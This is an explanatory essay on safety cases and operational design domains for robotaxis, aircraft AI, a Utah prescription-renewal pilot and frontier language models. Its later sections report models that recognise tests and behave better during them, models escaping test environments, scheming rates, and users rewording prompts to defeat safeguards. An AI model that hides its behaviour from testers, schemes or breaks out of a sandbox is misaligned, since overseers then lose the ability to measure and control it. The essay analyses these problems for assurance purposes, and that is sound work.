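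Reports differ on when Regulation 185 takes effect. Connected Automated Driving expected it about a month after adoption, while an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date is more plausible, because Regulation 157 took effect seven months after its adoption in June 2020. Officials were still working out what evidence should be enough. They planned to discuss a revised guide for manufacturers and authorities in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A separate UN group on AI in vehicles plans a reference document for June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

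Much will depend on how competent each authority is. When Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval, Britain's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. This spares each country from repeating a large review, but one authority's mistake could then affect several countries. Local authorities still need to check that their roads fit the approved ODD.

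The EU had its own rules before the UN acted. According to the text on EUR-Lex, driving systems are too complex to assess by tests alone, so the manufacturer must also document that its system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. As adopted in 2022, the regulation suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation but allows manufacturers to justify other measures. By the zero-failure bound, showing that a system meets this limit from road data alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving 12 hours a day would need about two years and three months. No manufacturer could collect that record before its first approval, so manufacturers can only use the limit as a guide when arguing from other evidence.

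Britain's Act separates permission for the vehicle from permission to run a service without a driver. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself. The government must write safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make the roads safer overall. Giving regulators false safety information, or withholding it, can be a crime. In June 2025, the government announced that pilots of driverless passenger services would begin in spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. It planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

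### Self-certification and the Zoox exemption

The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that American federal standards were written mainly for vehicles with human drivers, and that NHTSA uses investigations and recalls to evaluate automated vehicles. A company can therefore install its driving system in a conventional car that already meets the standards without first proving to NHTSA that the system drives well. Some states, including California, do require permits.

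Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, certified that its vehicle met the equipment standards even though it has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. In a letter to NHTSA, Zoox said it had done so in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards, but acknowledged that the agency considered some human controls and visibility aids compulsory. NHTSA later closed its investigation and gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations, on condition that the company removed or covered its statements of compliance.

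On 30 July 2026, NHTSA announced a commercial exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. It runs for two years and waives parts of eight standards, including those for wipers, mirrors, brakes and crash protection (NHTSA, 2026). In *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* (2026), the law firm Baker Donelson sees this as a move from prescribed designs to demonstrated performance.

NHTSA mainly judged the performance of the vehicle's equipment. It had to find that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met the waived standards. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the vehicle's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements, but added that "we still want to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately", according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*. The exemption is therefore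 weak evidence that the software can drive safely in a city.

NHTSA will judge Zoox's driving in stages, through "operational authorizations" that it can widen as the technology matures. Zoox must publish maps of where it operates and report crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption. This staged process is closer to approving an ODD than ordinary self-certification is, and it limits how many people a mistake can affect. Some faults will still be discovered only on public roads. In June, a Zoox vehicle drove into an active fire scene in Las Vegas because it could not detect heavy smoke, and the company recalled the software on all 105 of its vehicles (Quartz (2026)).

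NHTSA also plans the first federal performance standards for automated driving. *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million research consortium to prepare them. Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029, but a three-year project that began in July 2026 would run until mid-2029. The agency may be able to use early results, or the standards may be late.

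These standards will probably look quite different from the UN rules, because American law requires a federal safety standard to be objective. A repeatable test in which a car must brake for a pedestrian dummy at 40 km/h would qualify, but an assessor's opinion that a safety case is convincing probably would not. The dummy test is easier to enforce, but a car that passed it could still drive into smoke. Congress could change the system, and a bill introduced in February 2026 would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. At the end of June, Inside Global Tech (2026) still described the path to a comprehensive federal law as uncertain.

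### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation regulators are moving more gradually toward accepting learned components, starting with functions that leave a person in charge. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI into three levels. A level 1 system assists a person, for example by pointing out a runway on a display. A level 2 system works with a person and may carry out actions, but the person can oversee it and take over. A level 3 system acts largely or entirely without human oversight. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) does not cover level 3, the level closest to a driverless robotaxi.

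The guidance adds a learning process to the usual development of aircraft software. Engineers first define an ODD for the learned component itself, including the range and distribution of each parameter. They specify data to match that ODD, keep separate sets for training and testing, and check that each set is complete and representative. After training, they test how well the model generalises, convert it for the aircraft's computer, and test it again in case the conversion changed its behaviour. The model then stays fixed and does not learn in flight.

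Suppose a camera system helps a pilot find the runway. Engineers divide its domain into ten distance bands, five sideways positions, five light levels and four kinds of weather, which gives 1,000 cells. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system misses fewer than 1 per cent of runways in a given cell, they need about 300 independent images from that cell without a miss, or 300,000 images for all the cells. This is feasible because the domain is small and because the pilot is also looking for the runway, so the permitted error rate can be fairly high. Testing each cell for one miss in a million would take 3 billion images. Even then, a condition that no parameter describes, such as fresh snow hiding the runway's edges, would be what Kaakai and colleagues call novelty data.

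This guidance is not binding. In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, again for levels 1 and 2, as a step towards rules. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard, known as ARP6983 and ED-324. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal, and its planned first edition covered only models trained before they enter service. An applicant with a learned component therefore has to agree with the regulator on much of the evidence case by case.

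### Can anyone check a safety case for a city?

Supporters value safety cases because no fixed list of tests could suit a motorway lorry, a shuttle and a robotaxi. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomed the UN rules as not tied to a particular technology or use. A written argument also gives critics specific claims to challenge. If a developer claims that stopping is safe on every permitted street, a fire department can name a street where it isn't. After a software update, engineers can look for the claims it affects and renew the evidence for those first.

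One objection to safety cases is that developers write them to persuade. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports their conclusion. She recommended that they try to show how it could be unsafe.

In 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its recent safety case had missed a serious fire hazard that had been present for decades. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

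Small doubts also add up. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each of the five claims in the robotaxi example, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is 77 per cent. A real safety case can contain hundreds of claims. Some support each other, so multiplying all their probabilities would be too pessimistic, but an assessor who approves claims one at a time can overestimate the strength of the whole case.

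On either view, a good safety case is not proof. The two views differ mostly on whether outsiders can find its gaps. An inspector can check that every metro platform has doors by visiting the platforms, but no comparable inspection can confirm that a list of a city's hazards is complete. Regulators can make the review more demanding by giving assessors the raw test data, paying them to look for counterexamples, and making developers state in advance which events in service would disprove a claim. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), accordingly calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

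## Can a general-purpose AI model have an operational design domain?

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no operational design domain of its own, because people use the same model to draft letters, write software and ask about their health. A particular deployment of the model can have one if its operator limits the task and enforces the limits by some means other than the model. Some of the methods that work in narrow domains can then be used, but they support claims about that deployment, not about the model.

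### Khlaaf's argument

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf argued that risk assessment has to start from a defined domain. Most audits of AI systems examined general properties without stating the conditions of use. She called evaluating the safety of a general model "intractable" because it has so many possible applications, each with its own risks. She compared this with aviation, where an authority certifies a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than a "generic" vehicle for every domain.

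Khlaaf also separated safety from alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values. She treated alignment as one of the system's requirements, and a system can meet its requirements and still cause harm. For example, a model might follow its operator's instructions perfectly in a job it should not have been given. Her distinction resembles the one between verification and validation.

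Her proposal extends the ODD from cars to AI in general and divides it into five categories: the application, the people involved, the "vector" (the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as its training data or its interface), protected characteristics such as race or age, and assets such as data and money. Assessors choose one application, go through the other categories and record each hazard with its severity and frequency. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier that misses cancers on non-white skin because its training data under-represent some groups of patients. She rates this hazard "critical" in severity and "probable" in frequency.

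Khlaaf's lists contain eight kinds of people, six vectors, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which give 6,384 combinations for each application. Assessors could work through the relevant ones to find hazards, but the combinations do not limit what the system will receive the way a rainfall limit does for a car. The paper also does not cover the likelihood of each hazard, because the design of a model determines how it learns and not what it learns. Assessors can use her framework to organise a risk assessment, but they have to get the failure rates from another source.

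### Assessing capabilities instead of uses

AI developers assess some hazards without specifying a use. If a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, it cannot do so in any setting, so developers don't need to list the settings. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI (2026) still calls this framework the foundation of its approach.

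A proposal of 30 November 2026 would extend the idea to the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, with a first threshold that depends on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. One suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better. If a model gives the correct next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. Perplexity can rank models on the same text, but it doesn't measure what people will do with them.

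The case for assessing capabilities is strongest while a model lacks them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists total inability to cause a catastrophe first among four kinds of safety argument. One successful test proves that a model has a capability, but inability is hard to show because a failed test may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly. Developers' policies therefore call for evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models.

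Once a model has a dangerous capability, its developer has to argue that the safeguards will work. Whether they do depends on who can use the model, which tools it has and how hard people try to bypass the safeguards. These are conditions of use, so the developer has to specify an operational design domain to make the argument.

Capability thresholds also leave out most ordinary harm. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A model that suggested the wrong dose of a common drug to one patient in 10,000 would probably not cross any threshold. To assess that hazard, an assessor would need to know that the model gives medical advice, who receives it and who checks it. Trail of Bits, the security firm that published Khlaaf's paper, made the related point to the US government that accountability works only against claims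 somebody has already specified.

### What a robotaxi has and a chatbot lacks

Even in a wide operational design domain, a robotaxi has the bounded task of carrying people along roads. Engineers can derive many of its hazards from its position, its speed and the people nearby. A chatbot produces text, and the same paragraph about a drug's toxicity could help a nurse or a poisoner. Engineers therefore cannot list the output's hazards without knowing how the reader will use the text.

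The operational profile of a chatbot also changes in response to its failures. People search for wording that defeats its safeguards and publish what they find. Suppose one phrasing in a million produces a forbidden answer. Ordinary users may rarely type one, but a program that tries a million random phrasings has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and everyone who copies it may succeed. The zero-failure bound assumes a constant failure rate, but the rate could jump overnight without any change to the software.

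A chatbot's nearest equivalent to a minimal risk condition is a refusal. Refusing often does little harm, but it could be dangerous for somebody asking what to do about an overdose. Users can also try to get around a refusal, for example by claiming to be a doctor or by dividing the question into parts that look harmless. A metro passenger cannot get a train past the end of its movement authority this way, because the protection software has no input for arguments. Stopping safely is harder still for an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, because it might stop after deleting the old files but before writing the new ones.

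### Benchmarks and tests that a model recognises

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers score a model. The score would be evidence of how the model performs in a domain if the tasks were a representative sample of the work in that domain, but benchmarks rarely come with an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of task occurs in use. The model may also have seen the same or similar questions in its training data.

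For example, Doctronic, a health company whose AI system handles prescription renewals in Utah, told regulators that the system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Four mismatches in 500 support a mismatch rate below about 1.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, for urgent-care cases of the same kind. Renewals are different because an urgent-care patient usually arrives with a new complaint, while someone who has taken the same tablets for three years may feel well and still need a blood test. The result provides little evidence about how often the system would miss that need.

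Another problem arises if a model recognises a test and behaves better during it. OpenAI advised developers in September 2026 to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds for halting work, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* reports. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let b be the rate of harmful behaviour in real use and r the share of tests that the model recognises. If it behaves harmlessly whenever it recognises a test, the rate that testers see is:

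observed rate = (1 − r) × b

If b is one in 1,000 and r is 90 per cent, the observed failure rate is one in 10,000. The model then has a 74 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests, instead of 5 per cent under the zero-failure bound.

A driving simulator needs only to reproduce whatever affects the car's behaviour, but a test for a language model also has to keep the model from recognising that it is being tested. Although developers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, a model might recognise a test without its reasoning showing this. Models under test in 2026 reached real systems outside the test environment, so developers also have to validate the environment's boundary.

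### Permissions and filters

Restricting what a model can do is more dependable than telling it what not to do. If a conventional program handles payments and rejects any above £50, no input to the model can cause a larger payment. The model proposes an action and fixed rules determine whether to allow it, much as the driverless train's kernel determines how to use the perception reports.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes restricting models during training with sandboxes that limit their privileges, virtual machines that isolate their work, and clusters with no live internet access. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This tests the restrictions against capable models, but a failed escape shows only that those models did not find a gap.

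Permissions limit the kinds of action a model can take, but the model still chooses the specific action. For example, a £50 payment limit would still allow a £40 payment to a fraudster.

A filter can block requests or answers that fall outside the task. Recognizing a request for medical advice, for example, takes some understanding of language, so the filter is often another learned component. If forbidden requests are rare, most of its alarms will then be false, as with a detector of unfamiliar images. People can also reword a request until it gets through. If the filter and the model learned from similar data, the same wording may cause errors in both.

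### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot combines limits on the task with human review. In January 2026, the state agreed to let Doctronic's system renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider had already prescribed the drug, according to a letter from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026). State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

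According to Becker's Hospital Review, the prescription-renewal system covers 190 common drugs and excludes pain medication, ADHD medication and injections. Patients must verify that they are in Utah. The system then reviews the prescription history, asks clinical questions, and either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician. Excluding drugs that people often misuse also makes the operational profile more stable, because fewer patients have a reason to lie.

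Physicians were still reviewing every recommendation when the state published its first five months of results. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed on the other 28 per cent. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages give:

| System's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
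|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65, wanting more information, such as laboratory results |
| Pass to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87, judging this too cautious |

Without review, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would therefore have led to a renewal before the physician had enough information. Many of those renewals may have been safe, so this is not a rate of harm. Nor is the 91 per cent agreement on renewals a safety rate, because the physicians judged each case from the information the system had gathered. They could ask for a missing test but might not notice a symptom the patient never mentioned.

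Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the system was to handle later ones alone. By the zero-failure bound, 250 renewals without a dangerous error support a rate below about 1.2 per cent. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, physicians would have a 78 per cent chance of finding none in the first 250. To show a rate below one in 1,000 for each of the 190 drugs separately, they would have to review about 570,000 renewals without finding a dangerous one. A national service might reach that number.

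The limits on the task would make several methods usable again:

| Method | What engineers can do within the limits | What they still cannot establish this way |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Prove that conventional code allows only listed drugs, unchanged doses and permitted durations | Whether the patient should still take the drug |
| Scenario testing | Test all 17,955 pairs of the 190 drugs for known interactions | Interactions with unreported drugs or illnesses |
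| Failure statistics | Count renewals that physicians judge unsafe | Very low error rates, or the effect of a new model |
| Monitoring with a safe stop | Pass doubtful cases to a physician | Problems that neither the patient nor the records reveal |

The safe stop works only if a physician answers before the patient's tablets run out, so a surge of requests could cause the same kind of queue as in San Francisco.

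The limits help redundancy less, because language models often make the same errors. Doctronic's platform consults several language models and takes their consensus, according to Fleetwood's newsletter article *'Doctronic' Artificial Intelligence Prescribes Medicine in Utah*, which cites Business Insider. Referring a case to a physician whenever any model objects would be safer, but it would give physicians more work.

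The main dispute is whether renewing a prescription is as narrow a task as it sounds. The medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot because a renewal can require a physician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and check for side effects. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). For example, the system cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but a pharmacist can (Drug Topics, 2026). The domain allows a narrow set of actions but covers a wider range of patient conditions, many of which the system cannot observe.

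Access to health records would provide more information. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Utah's AI office considered requiring such access and compared its benefits with the information clinicians ordinarily have when renewing a prescription. That is a reasonable benchmark for the quality of care, but a clinician without the record may know the patient or be able to examine them.

The wider programme has already moved beyond renewals. In October 2026, Utah added three pilots, including one for initial acne prescriptions (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians will review that system's work in three stages. A first prescription requires a diagnosis, whereas a renewal relies on an existing one. A good record in renewals would therefore provide little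 evidence of how a system would perform on first prescriptions, just as Waymo's record on city streets did not establish how its cars would behave on freeways.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers have also proposed safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general models. In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of such arguments using a definition from Britain's AI Safety Institute, under which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A general model has neither a given application nor a given environment. Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible and hoped instead for a checkable argument, ideally one that puts an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe.

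Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that much of this work uses the term "safety case" without following the method. It concentrates on testing a finished model for dangerous capabilities, whereas the safety of an aircraft also depends on decisions made throughout its design. They also point out that developers have not agreed which hazards to include. For example, it is unclear whether a model pursuing the wrong goal counts as a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage.

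The paper's example starts from the claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It supports this claim with evidence about two hazards: deception by the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The example is illustrative, but a full safety case would still need grounds for believing that no other hazard could cause a catastrophe.

The evidence is also hard to turn into a rate. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. That work reported reducing scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent in tests. Without an operational profile, nobody can convert those percentages into a frequency in real use.

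On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends, among other measures, that developers avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, keep tamper-proof records and monitor agents live. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.

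Training is in some ways a narrower domain than public use. The developer controls the computers, the network and the tasks, and can usually stop a run, though it would lose time and money. This makes validation by construction more plausible, but a capable model might search for gaps in a sandbox more persistently than most people on a metro platform search for gaps in the doors. The safety case would still depend on a monitor that recognises harmful behaviour, including kinds that nobody has seen before. The managers with a veto would also work for the developer, whereas European railways require an independent assessor.

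OpenAI's September guidelines do not cover deployment. In November, the company said it reviews safety at each stage and had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its standards. It uses sandboxing heavily during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. As a model gains broader access and its domain widens, OpenAI has to rely more on controls on the surrounding system and on alignment, which also becomes harder to test.
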